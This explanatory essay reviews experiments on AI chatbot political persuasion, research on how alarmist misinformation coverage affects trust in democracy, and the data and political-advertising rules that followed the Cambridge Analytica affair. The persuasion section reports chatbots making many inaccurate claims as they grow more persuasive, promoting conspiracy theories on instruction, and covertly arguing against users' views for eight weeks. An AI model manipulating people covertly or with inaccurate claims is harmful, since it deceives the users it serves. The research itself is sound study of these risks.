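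Some campaigns used a newer tool, chatbots that exchange text messages with voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". These chatbots are harder to dismiss than AI-made videos because studies have found much larger effects from conversations than from advertisements.

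### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Until about 2024, the research on AI persuasion was mostly reassuring. Experimenters typically had a model write one short message and measured whether readers changed their minds. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than untailored ones, and researchers expected larger models to be only slightly more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor letting people discuss it with the AI was much more effective than a single generic message. Larger experiments with newer models have since overturned the findings about conversation and model size, but the finding about tailoring has held up much better.

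The main experiments on this appeared in *Science* in December 2025. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

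They also varied the model, its instructions and its training, to find out which differences mattered.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4o | 2.94 pp (41% more) |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4.5 | 3.60 pp (52% more) |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 pp |
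| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 pp |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 pp |

Personalisation, the feature SCL/CA had sold, had the smallest effect, with no method adding as much as 1 pp. The researchers did not use Big Five scores, so this was not a direct test of psychographic targeting. But they gave some models better information than SCL/CA ever had, including the participant's own explanation of their opinion. They also trained models on personal details such as age, ideology and party.

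Facts and evidence were much more useful. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing" (drawing out the listener's own experiences) are well regarded among psychologists and campaigners, but both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Under other instructions, 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but only 62% were when it was told to pack in information. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, and nearly 30% of the claims made with it were inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. One model told to invent information made more false claims but was not significantly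 more persuasive.

Simon and Altay had hoped that AI would argue better for positions backed by good evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. The danger depends a good deal on what developers allow. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to try.

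*Just the Facts* (2026) also provides fairly direct evidence that no hidden psychological trick is involved. It describes an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which the researchers removed one feature of the chatbot at a time. The chatbot stayed about as persuasive when they dropped its instruction to persuade, told it to be brief, or informed participants that it would try to change their minds. Its effect fell sharply only when they barred it from using evidence and reasoned counterarguments.

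### Candidates as well as policies

People often hold weak opinions on policy, so a chatbot might change them without changing anyone's vote. In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change opinions of candidates during real campaigns (summarised for the journal by Vargiu and Nai, 2025, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). More than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support moved towards the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

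Each chatbot had more influence on people who opposed its candidate. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. Brewminate reports an average shift of about ten points in similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. Facts again worked better than emotional appeals. In every country studied, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

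Vargiu and Nai compared these results with political advertising, which they said shifts vote choices by less than 1 percentage point. The comparison is a little unfair because the chatbot results measure support, and someone whose support rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 still votes the same way. The 2016 advertising experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck are a better comparison. They found a small effect on a five-point scale, equal to about 1.25 points out of 100. On this rough conversion, the American chatbots had about twice the effect of an advertisement, and the Canadian and Polish ones had about eight times the effect.

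### Against champion debaters

By 2026, researchers were comparing AI with expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, either an AI or a person tried to persuade each participant by text message to adopt a position on a British policy issue. To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered £1,000 to the best.

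| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero.

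The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how many claims it can make in a short conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The sums were small, but participants were giving away real money, which answers the complaint that they only tell researchers what they want to hear.

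Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new chance to give about four and a half months later.

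### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

All of these participants had agreed to sit down and discuss a topic chosen by researchers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to ordinary life. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks:

- The first group's chatbot secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
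- The second group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group had an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. In standard deviations, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, so by that measure the open conversation was about ten times as effective, not 21 times.

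The open conversation confirmed that chatbots can be highly persuasive, and the covert condition suggested why this might matter less outside an experiment. People use chatbots for recipes, homework and work emails, so a chatbot that tries to persuade them only when they mention an economic policy may rarely have the opportunity. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument.

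The result is reassuring about one scenario, in which a company quietly slants a popular assistant, but less so about a chatbot that raises politics itself or one that people consult about how to vote. The experiment also covered only one policy. If a company could move a whole electorate by 1 percentage point in eight weeks, that would be enough to change a close election.

### Why both sets of findings can be true

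Researchers have found large effects in experiments but no clear effects in elections, a difference that can be explained by how much attention people pay. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes, while a campaign has to persuade them to do it unpaid when they could be doing something else. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, noted that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure". David Rand, who worked on several of the experiments, similarly said that it is hard for campaigns to get people to engage with a bot at all (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

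Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters and 2% of them stay for a full conversation. If it wins over 10% of those people, which is generous, the campaign gains 2,000 votes. A plain advertisement that persuades 0.2% of a million viewers gains as many. The chatbot is 50 times as persuasive per person, but only 20,000 people talk to it. If the conversations happened months before the election and the effect faded as it did in the 2026 experiments, fewer than 300 of the votes would be left.

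If the share of voters who stayed to talk rose to 20% in this example, the campaign would gain 20,000 votes, nearly twice Trump's 2016 margin in Michigan. Nobody has published good figures on how many voters hold a real conversation with a campaign's chatbot, or whether those who do are mostly supporters already. These are probably the most useful things researchers could now measure.

Chatbots may already be competitive on price. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cited an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If the estimate is roughly right, AI persuasion can still be useful even though limited attention makes it expensive.

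It is also unclear how much warning voters would help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuaded people less on British policy issues when the researchers disclosed the attempt to persuade. The same disclosure made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiment. The effect may depend on the subject or on the wording of the warning.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asked whether success in these studies carries over to the real world and answered with an unqualified "no". He argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks chatbots are already deciding elections, but his answer is too confident. Campaigns have only recently begun to text voters with chatbots, and an effect of 1 percentage point would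 be as hard to see in 2026 as it was in 2024.

### The wrong mechanism

Many of the warnings were wrong about how AI would influence voters. People who had learned from the SCL/CA affair to fear secret personality matching expected AI to do the same thing more cheaply, and others expected floods of convincing fakes. The persuasive effect researchers have repeatedly found comes instead from chatbots that openly argue a case and make more claims than a person can check, and personalisation adds very little to it.

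For that reason, AI persuasion isn't necessarily hype just because psychographic targeting was oversold and deepfakes did not wreck the 2024 elections. The evidence for those two conclusions concerns advertisements, personality scores and fake videos, and we can learn little from it about the effect of a ten-minute argument with a chatbot. People who predicted an Armageddon cannot claim vindication either. Researchers have shown that chatbots can change opinions, but not that they have changed the result of an election.

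Simon's own writing is a good example of how to handle this. In 2025 he and Altay wrote that language models were persuasive but not necessarily more so than the best existing messages. In September 2026 he wrote that AI persuasion is real, and that five years earlier he would have been "pretty skeptical" of a chatbot outdoing experienced fundraisers. He still thinks winning attention is the hard part. He could change his mind about how persuasive AI is without abandoning his view of elections, because he had kept the two claims separate.

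Tadepalli quoted Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, who predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Altman was describing the power of something he sells, as Alexander Nix had, so readers who remembered Nix had good reason to be suspicious. But on the narrow point of persuasion by text message, Altman has been largely right, and more accurate than most forecasters. Nix never produced a test of his product, but researchers at universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested chatbots like Altman's in randomised experiments on tens of thousands of people.

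## What alarming messages do to public trust

A story about secret manipulation can change how people feel about an election even if the manipulation failed. Researchers have studied this mostly through warnings about misinformation. People who think misinformation sways other voters tend to be less satisfied with democracy, and in one experiment a single alarming article made readers slightly more willing to restrict speech. The experimental evidence is mixed on whether such warnings also lower satisfaction with democracy. Nobody seems to have tested whether the SCL/CA story had any of these effects.

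### Other people's gullibility

Suppose Okafor, the candidate who wanted a flood barrier, wins by 500 votes. A week later a newspaper reports that her consultants secretly used personality scores to target voters with frightening advertisements. The advertisements changed nobody's vote. A man who voted for her opponent reads the report. He may never have seen the advertisements, and he knows they did not work on him, but he supposes they worked on plenty of other people. Because 500 votes isn't many, he now thinks Okafor won by a trick. The report has lowered his trust in the election.

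Communication researchers call his assumption presumed influence, the belief that media messages sway other people, whether or not they do. People also tend to think harmful messages affect others more than themselves, which is called the third-person effect.

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, asked roughly 600 people in Britain and the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they and others could spot false news. Participants gave themselves about 5.1, their friends and family 4.2, and people in general 3.5 in Britain and 3.3 in the United States. 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable than they themselves were. Many of them may have been right, because the participants were fairly well educated, but three-quarters of a whole population can't be harder to fool than its typical member.

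The same survey tested five possible reasons for fearing misinformation, including a dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The third-person effect was the best predictor in both countries, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.30. Low confidence in strangers mattered most, while doubts about friends and family had no significant link with fear. All five reasons together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how much people worry. In a second survey, the people who worried most were the most willing to share alarmist headlines about misinformation, which may help such stories spread.

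Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021) explained in *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction* why trust in an election could suffer even if misinformation changed no votes. People will usually accept losing if they think the rules were fair. If they believe that someone tricked other voters, the contest no longer looks fair to them, and they may become less committed to its rules.

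Some loss of trust is deserved, though. The Trump campaign's database did label millions of people "Deterrence", and a voter who learns this has good reason to trust campaigns less. The man in the Okafor case, however, lost trust over an effect that never happened.

### Surveys of voters

Nisbet and colleagues surveyed 2,474 Americans online in March 2020. Respondents rated how much false or misleading news influenced them and other voters. Those who thought it influenced others more, relative to themselves, were less satisfied with American electoral democracy. This perceived gap accounted for nearly 5% of the variation in satisfaction, and the pattern was similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

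People who paid more attention to politics were generally more satisfied with democracy. But among Democrats and independents, attentive people also presumed that misinformation had more influence on others, probably in part because the news covered it so heavily, and this belief was associated with lower satisfaction. The number of American television news stories mentioning misinformation rose from 1,875 in 2015 to 6,071 in 2019. Republicans showed no such pattern, perhaps because most of these stories were about an election their candidate had won.

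This study's title says that presumed influence "reduces" satisfaction, but a one-time survey cannot show that. Someone already fed up with democracy may find it easy to believe that other voters are easily fooled. Nisbet and colleagues acknowledged that they could not make strong claims about which came first.

Nisbet and Mortenson then worked with R. Kelly Garrett on a larger study, published in *Social Media + Society* in 2026. They surveyed a national panel in eight waves around the 2020 presidential election. The research centre that Nisbet directs describes the study in *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* (Northwestern's CCPP). When people saw misinformation as more widespread, or as more persuasive to others, they reported lower satisfaction with democracy.

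Questioning the same people repeatedly is an improvement. If a woman becomes less satisfied with democracy in the months when she grows more worried about other voters, her upbringing or lifelong temperament can't easily explain it, because neither has changed. Researchers can also check which shift came first. But they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time and caused both. Suppose she voted for Trump and heard him say in November 2020 that Democrats had stolen the election. His defeat and his claims could have made her both less satisfied with democracy and more convinced that the media had fooled other people, without either feeling causing the other. To deal with this problem, researchers have to decide at random who receives the alarming message.

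### An alarmist article and a balanced one

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, did this with articles about disinformation, which is false information that people spread deliberately. On 9 May 2022 they recruited 1,800 Americans through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. They dropped ten who failed an attention check and randomly divided the other 1,790 into three groups:

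- 596 people read an alarmist article in the style of a news report. It cited real academic studies and the reactions of real governments, and it contained nothing false.
- 590 people read a balanced article. It described the same studies in almost the same words, but added others which had found that online disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects.
- 604 people read nothing.

Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each group of readers differed from the people who read nothing. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

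| Attitude | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing made-up news as a big problem | +0.17* | −0.81* |
| Support for restricting speech online | +0.19* | +0.02 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19* | 0.00 |
| Accepting election results even if the winners used false information | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Support for free debate, whether or not opinions rest on proven facts | −0.10 | +0.01 |
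| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Exempting politicians and news organisations from fact-checks and removals | −0.16 | −0.05 |

The questions about speech made the downside of restrictions clear. One was whether the government should restrict false information online "even if it limits people from freely publishing or accessing information". Some limits might be worth having if the danger were great enough, but readers may accept them to stop a danger much smaller than the one they imagine.

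The alarmist article had small effects. A change of 0.19 points is equivalent to about one reader in five moving one step along the scale. The effects were also uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals only just excluded zero (0.01 to 0.38 for restricting speech and −0.37 to −0.01 for satisfaction). The experiment measured six attitudes besides the perceived danger. If these were unrelated, at least one would look significant by chance in about a quarter of such experiments, though two would be much rarer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch said that other researchers should check the result on satisfaction.

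The researchers had expected small effects, partly because people were already worried. Participants who read no article rated made-up news 5.6 out of 7 as a problem, which left little room for an article to increase concern. The researchers also expected the effects to build up as people see more warnings. That is plausible, but an experiment with a single article can't show it.

The balanced article makes this a much better experiment because it helps separate the effect of alarmist coverage from the effect of simply bringing up disinformation. It covered the same subject and cited the same studies as the alarmist article, yet it had no detectable effect on satisfaction or on support for restrictions. This suggests that the alarmist article affected both because it left out context. The balanced article also lowered the perceived danger almost five times as much as the alarmist one raised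 it, probably because most readers had heard many warnings but few figures on how many people false stories reach.

However, the "balanced" article may not have been very balanced. In a trial run, 150 other people rated how big a problem each article said made-up news was, from 1 ("no problem at all") to 7. They gave the alarmist article 6.7 and the balanced one 2.2. The experiment didn't test an article that readers would put at 4 or 5, which would be closer to what most people mean by balance, so the result is better evidence for reassuring readers than for giving them a nuanced account.

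### Three experiments, three answers

As part of their 2026 study, Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett ran an experiment around the 2022 midterm elections. Some participants saw messages describing online misinformation as highly influential, and others saw messages describing it as relatively rare. According to Northwestern's CCPP, both groups were less satisfied with democracy than a control group. This suggests that even a calming message can do harm, perhaps by reminding people of a problem they weren't thinking about.

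*Too Much Alarmism?*, a conference paper by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, compares an alarmist message, a reassuring one and a balanced one that acknowledged the threat but stressed what individuals could do about it. It gives preliminary results from Austria and the Czech Republic, with 2,300 participants in each country. The study found no effect on satisfaction with democracy from any of the messages. The alarmist message made people see a greater threat to democracy, and it increased polarisation compared with the other two. The balanced message made people more likely to speak up against false claims, which is a good reason to use it even if it doesn't change satisfaction with democracy.

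Alarming messages lowered satisfaction with democracy in two of the three experiments, and calmer messages also lowered it in one of those two. The results may differ partly because those two experiments took place in the United States, where the losing side had recently refused to accept the result of a presidential election. The calmer messages also differed a good deal from one another. And if the true effect is as small as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch estimated, some experiments will miss it by chance. A single alarming message may slightly lower Americans' satisfaction with their democracy, but this is not established. There is more consistent evidence that alarming messages make people see a bigger threat.

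Another experiment is closer to the Okafor story because it concerned a specific organisation that really had tried to influence voters. Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Russian meddling in U.S. elections*, gave 916 American social media users news reports that described the effect of Russia's Internet Research Agency on Americans as either certain or uncertain. The wording made no significant difference to whether readers thought the agency had influenced the public in general. It did affect how much they thought the agency had influenced Republicans and Democrats, and these beliefs were related to their confidence in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The evidence for the link with confidence is weaker than for the effect of wording, because researchers can randomly assign a news report but not what a reader concludes from it.

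### Doubts about true news

A warning about false news might also make people doubt true news. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on their group, the posts were fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, either in the usual form or in a version the researchers hoped would do less harm. Everyone, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of three true and two invented statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

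Among Americans, the usual kind of news coverage lowered the ratings of false statements by 0.14 points and of true ones by 0.13. When the coverage added that misinformation is not widespread, the drop for false statements grew to 0.27 points, but the drop for true ones stayed at 0.13. In Poland, most of the posts also made people more doubtful of true statements. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where participants were younger.

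This looks worse for balanced messages than Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment did, but the posts here gave little context. They included no figures on how rare misinformation is, and more than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in what they saw. The harm was also brief and fairly narrow. Most of the posts did not change people's trust in institutions such as journalists, scientists and the government. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had gone.

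Even so, a little extra doubt can be harmful, because most news that people see is true. Suppose a woman reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning makes her reject an extra 4% of the true stories and 10% of the false ones. On average, she rejects almost four more true stories to avoid half a false one. She needs to get better at telling true stories from false ones. Of the methods the researchers tested, only fact-checks helped people do this, and only in the United States.

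An *Author Correction* (2024) added funding from Meta to the team's declaration of competing interests. The original article had mentioned the money only in its acknowledgements. Meta no doubt wants the public to hear fewer warnings about its platforms. But the researchers had published their plan before collecting the data, which limited their freedom to look for a convenient result.

People can also come to trust some sources more as they lose trust in others. Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which reading about misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more, because it raised the value they placed on traditional journalistic standards. It had no measurable effect on political trust. A reader who trusted Facebook less and newspapers more after the SCL/CA story would fit this pattern, and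 that was a sensible reaction to the data misuse.

### Correcting an exaggerated fear

If exaggeration does harm, correcting it should help. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans how common bad behaviour was online. On average, respondents thought that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when about 3% had, and that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when 8.5% had. A few very active accounts produce most of the harmful material, and people wrongly assume that many users are posting it.

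The size of the public's error about Reddit depends on the definition of toxic. The 3% figure is the share of users who had posted a comment that software predicted nine in ten readers would find toxic. With a threshold of five in ten, the share rises to about 33%, and the public's guess is much closer.

The researchers then randomly divided 611 people into two groups. One group made its estimates and learned the real figures, and the other read about the history of Reddit. The people who learned the figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline among their fellow Americans. They were also less likely to underestimate how many others shared their dislike of harmful content. But they were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting, and a few paragraphs of correction could hardly be expected to change such broad attitudes. The improvements may not last, since the effects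 of the imitation Facebook posts disappeared quickly.

Altay and Acerbi pointed out that even an exaggerated warning may also have benefits, such as pushing social media companies to release data or prompting people to correct falsehoods. They expected these benefits to shrink once the public knew about the problem. By that reasoning, the alarm over SCL/CA did most of its good in the first weeks, when many people learned that an app could take data about them because a friend had used it.

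### From misinformation to psychographic targeting

Almost all of this research concerns misinformation, and psychographic targeting could affect trust differently. People believe they can recognise a false story, which is partly why they feel safer than everyone else. The SCL/CA story described messages that worked without voters noticing. Readers who believed it might have worried about their own votes as well as other people's, and so shown less of a third-person effect. The hidden influence might also have made them trust the election result even less. Researchers could test both possibilities, but the misinformation experiments can't show whether either is true.

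The closest evidence comes from Austria, where researchers surveyed 524 people twice before the 2019 national election, in the summer and in September. People who perceived more political microtargeting in the first survey had less trust in democracy in the second, though they also became more interested in politics. Low trust in the first survey did not predict perceiving more microtargeting later, which makes it less likely that distrust came first. But only about half of the original participants completed the second survey, and the questions were about microtargeting in general rather than targeting based on personality scores.

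No survey seems to have compared trust in elections shortly before and shortly after the newspapers published the story in March 2018, which would be a more direct test. Confident statements that the affair, or the exaggerated version of it, damaged faith in democracy therefore rest on studies of other subjects. Even a before-and-after survey would have been hard to interpret, because Russian interference was in the news in the same months, and people who already resented the Brexit or Trump result had the most reason to follow the story.

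An experiment could still answer much of the question. Researchers could randomly give people the story as many heard it in 2018, an accurate account of what SCL/CA did, or nothing. The accurate account would have to include the misused data and the false assurance to quiz-takers, so it should lower trust in Facebook and in political consultants. If only the 2018 version lowered trust in the election results, the exaggeration would account for that drop.

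## Which laws and platform rules the affair produced

Lawmakers and technology companies acted on the SCL/CA story long before anyone had studied how such stories affect trust. From 2018 they changed the rules on personal data, political advertising and researchers' access to social media. The firm's misuse of people's data, which regulators confirmed, is enough to justify some of these measures, but others make sense only if targeted messages strongly influence voters, which experiments have not shown.

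The affair also gets credit for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it did not cause. ITPro's *Dystopian tech has failed to live up to the hype* suggested that the recent focus on privacy, including the GDPR, arguably rested on "an illusion". But EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)731* (2024) gives the regulation's adoption date as 27 April 2016, which was two months before the Brexit vote and almost two years before the scandal. People probably connect the GDPR with the scandal because it took effect in May 2018, when the scandal was still in the news.

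### California's privacy act

California's governor signed the state's Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June 2018. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) begins with the legislators' reasons for the act. One was the news that Cambridge Analytica, which they called a "data mining firm", had misused the data of tens of millions of people. They concluded that people wanted more control over their information, but did not claim that the firm had influenced an election.

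Since January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let Californians ask a business what data it holds on them, where it got the data and who else has received it. They can also have the data deleted or forbid the business to sell it. The act counts a business's inferences about a person as personal information, so Californians can ask to see a personality score that a business has calculated for them. David Carroll wanted this kind of explanation from SCL/CA and never got it. However, the act covers only for-profit businesses, so it does not apply to most campaigns.

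The scandal was only part of the cause of California's privacy act. Privacy campaigners had already drafted a ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes directly to voters. They sent an amended version to the state's attorney general on 17 November 2017, four months before the newspapers published their stories, according to Clarip's *Proposed California Consumer Privacy Rights Act Text*. The law firm Sidley's *California Enacts Broad Privacy Laws Modeled on GDPR* (2018) explains that legislators then rushed the act through as part of a compromise with the initiative's sponsor. The act would take effect only if the sponsor withdrew the initiative.

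California passed the law in haste, and it was not especially strict. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in the IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation*, called it "hastily drafted" and said it "utterly fails" to give people the privacy they had demanded after the scandal.

### Facebook restricts access to its data

On 4 April 2018 Facebook restricted the data that outside apps could collect through its application programming interfaces (APIs). Schroepfer, its technology chief, announced that apps could no longer see an event's guest list or a group's members. They also could not ask for users' religious or political views, relationship status or reading habits. Facebook turned off searches for users by phone number and email address because it believed outsiders could have used them to copy most users' public profiles. Schroepfer justified the changes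 as data protection and made no argument about elections.

None of these changes closed the gap that Kogan had used, because Facebook had already closed it in 2015.

The new restrictions made researchers' work much harder. Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, protested within three weeks in *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* (2018) and later described the damage in *After the ‘APIcalypse’*. Instagram, which Facebook owns, had planned to close its public API on 31 July 2018 but closed it without warning on 4 April. Netvizz, a tool that many academics used to study Facebook, failed a new review, and Facebook did not explain why. Twitter refused to renew its contract with Texifter, the only commercial data supplier that catered specifically to academics.

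Election researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review gave a small example of the data they lost, the screen names of people who commented on candidates' Facebook pages. In 2016 they could collect those names along with each comment and its time. Without the names, it is hard to tell whether a thousand comments came from a thousand people or from ten accounts.

Bruns suspected that the companies were using the scandal to escape scrutiny, and in a 2026 lecture, *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, he called it a "convenient excuse". The researchers Bastos and Walker pointed out that Facebook had imposed several limits in February 2018, before the scandal. That is consistent with his suspicion, but also with Facebook gradually tightening its privacy rules. Bruns wrote openly as an advocate for researchers, and he accepted that some of the changes might be good for privacy. Facebook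 also had a reason to review academics' access, because Kogan was a university researcher.

Whatever the motive, the restrictions made it harder for outsiders to check claims about political advertising, including exaggerated ones. Allcott and colleagues could remove advertisements from people's feeds only because Meta took part in their study.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), based on 180 survey responses and 19 interviews, found that researchers were frustrated with the application process. Those who got access often found the tools "clunky, unusable" or lacking the data they needed. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes similar problems, including gaps in the data and limits on what researchers may publish. The scandal isn't the only reason access is difficult. Twitter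 announced the end of free academic access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

### Twitter and Google limit political ads

In October 2019 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would stop taking political advertisements worldwide. One of the reasons he gave, in a series of posts reproduced in Democracy in Action's *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey Announces Twitter Will Stop All Political Advertising* (2019), was that political reach "should be earned, not bought", a view someone can hold even if political advertisements persuade nobody.

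Dorsey also argued that internet advertising is "very effective for commercial advertisers", and that in politics this power could "influence votes to affect the lives of millions". This argument does depend on persuasion, and it assumes that advertising that works on shoppers also works on voters.

The immediate prompt for Twitter's ban on political advertisements, which began on 22 November 2019, was probably a different controversy. Axios' *Twitter to stop accepting all political ads on the platform globally* (2019) noted that Facebook was then under attack for refusing to fact-check politicians' advertisements. In 2023, after Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it X, the company began taking political advertisements in the United States again.

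Google announced narrower limits three weeks after Dorsey's posts. Election advertisers could no longer upload voter lists or select people by political leaning, but they could still choose an audience by age, gender and postal code, or place an advertisement beside material on a chosen subject. Google said it wanted to improve voters' confidence in political advertisements, a reason that applies whether or not the advertisements work. The limits had little to do with personality. They removed targeting by party, which Tappin, Rand and colleagues later found to be among the few kinds of targeting that help persuade people.

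### What the EU regulation forbids

The EU relied most heavily on the persuasion claim. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2021) explains the new rules it proposed on political advertising. The report says the Cambridge Analytica scandal "revealed a need to address this phenomenon", meaning sophisticated targeting, and exposed the manipulation of voters' choices through "psychographic profiling". It also says the firm used data on more than 87 million Facebook users to target voters, far more people than SCL/CA received data on.

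By then, Denham's letter had been public for more than a year. But the Commission also acted because each country had its own rules on political advertising, which made working across borders expensive. This more mundane problem takes up much of the assessment.

The persuasion claim survived into the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024). In its preamble, lawmakers wrote that using personal data in this way leads to "ultimately, the manipulation of the electorate". The restrictions themselves are mostly about consent. An advertiser or platform may use personal data to target political advertisements online only on three conditions:

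1. Whoever controls the data collected it directly from the person.
2. The person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. Nobody used sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or health, to profile the person.

The regulation also bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age. Advertisements must carry labels showing who paid for them. Advertisers that use targeting must disclose which groups they aimed at and whether they used AI. Researchers and journalists can ask for this information, normally for free.

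SCL/CA's 2014 project would have failed all three conditions. It got the friends' data through other people's accounts, the friends had not agreed to anything, and a like for "the Bible" can reveal someone's religion. A regulator could establish each of these facts without knowing whether the project had changed any votes.

The regulation does not ban psychographic targeting as such, because personality is not on the list of sensitive data. A campaign could still give people a Big Five questionnaire and, with their explicit consent, use the answers to choose which advertisements they see.

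### Google and Meta withdraw

The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. By then, neither Google nor Meta was selling political advertisements in the EU.

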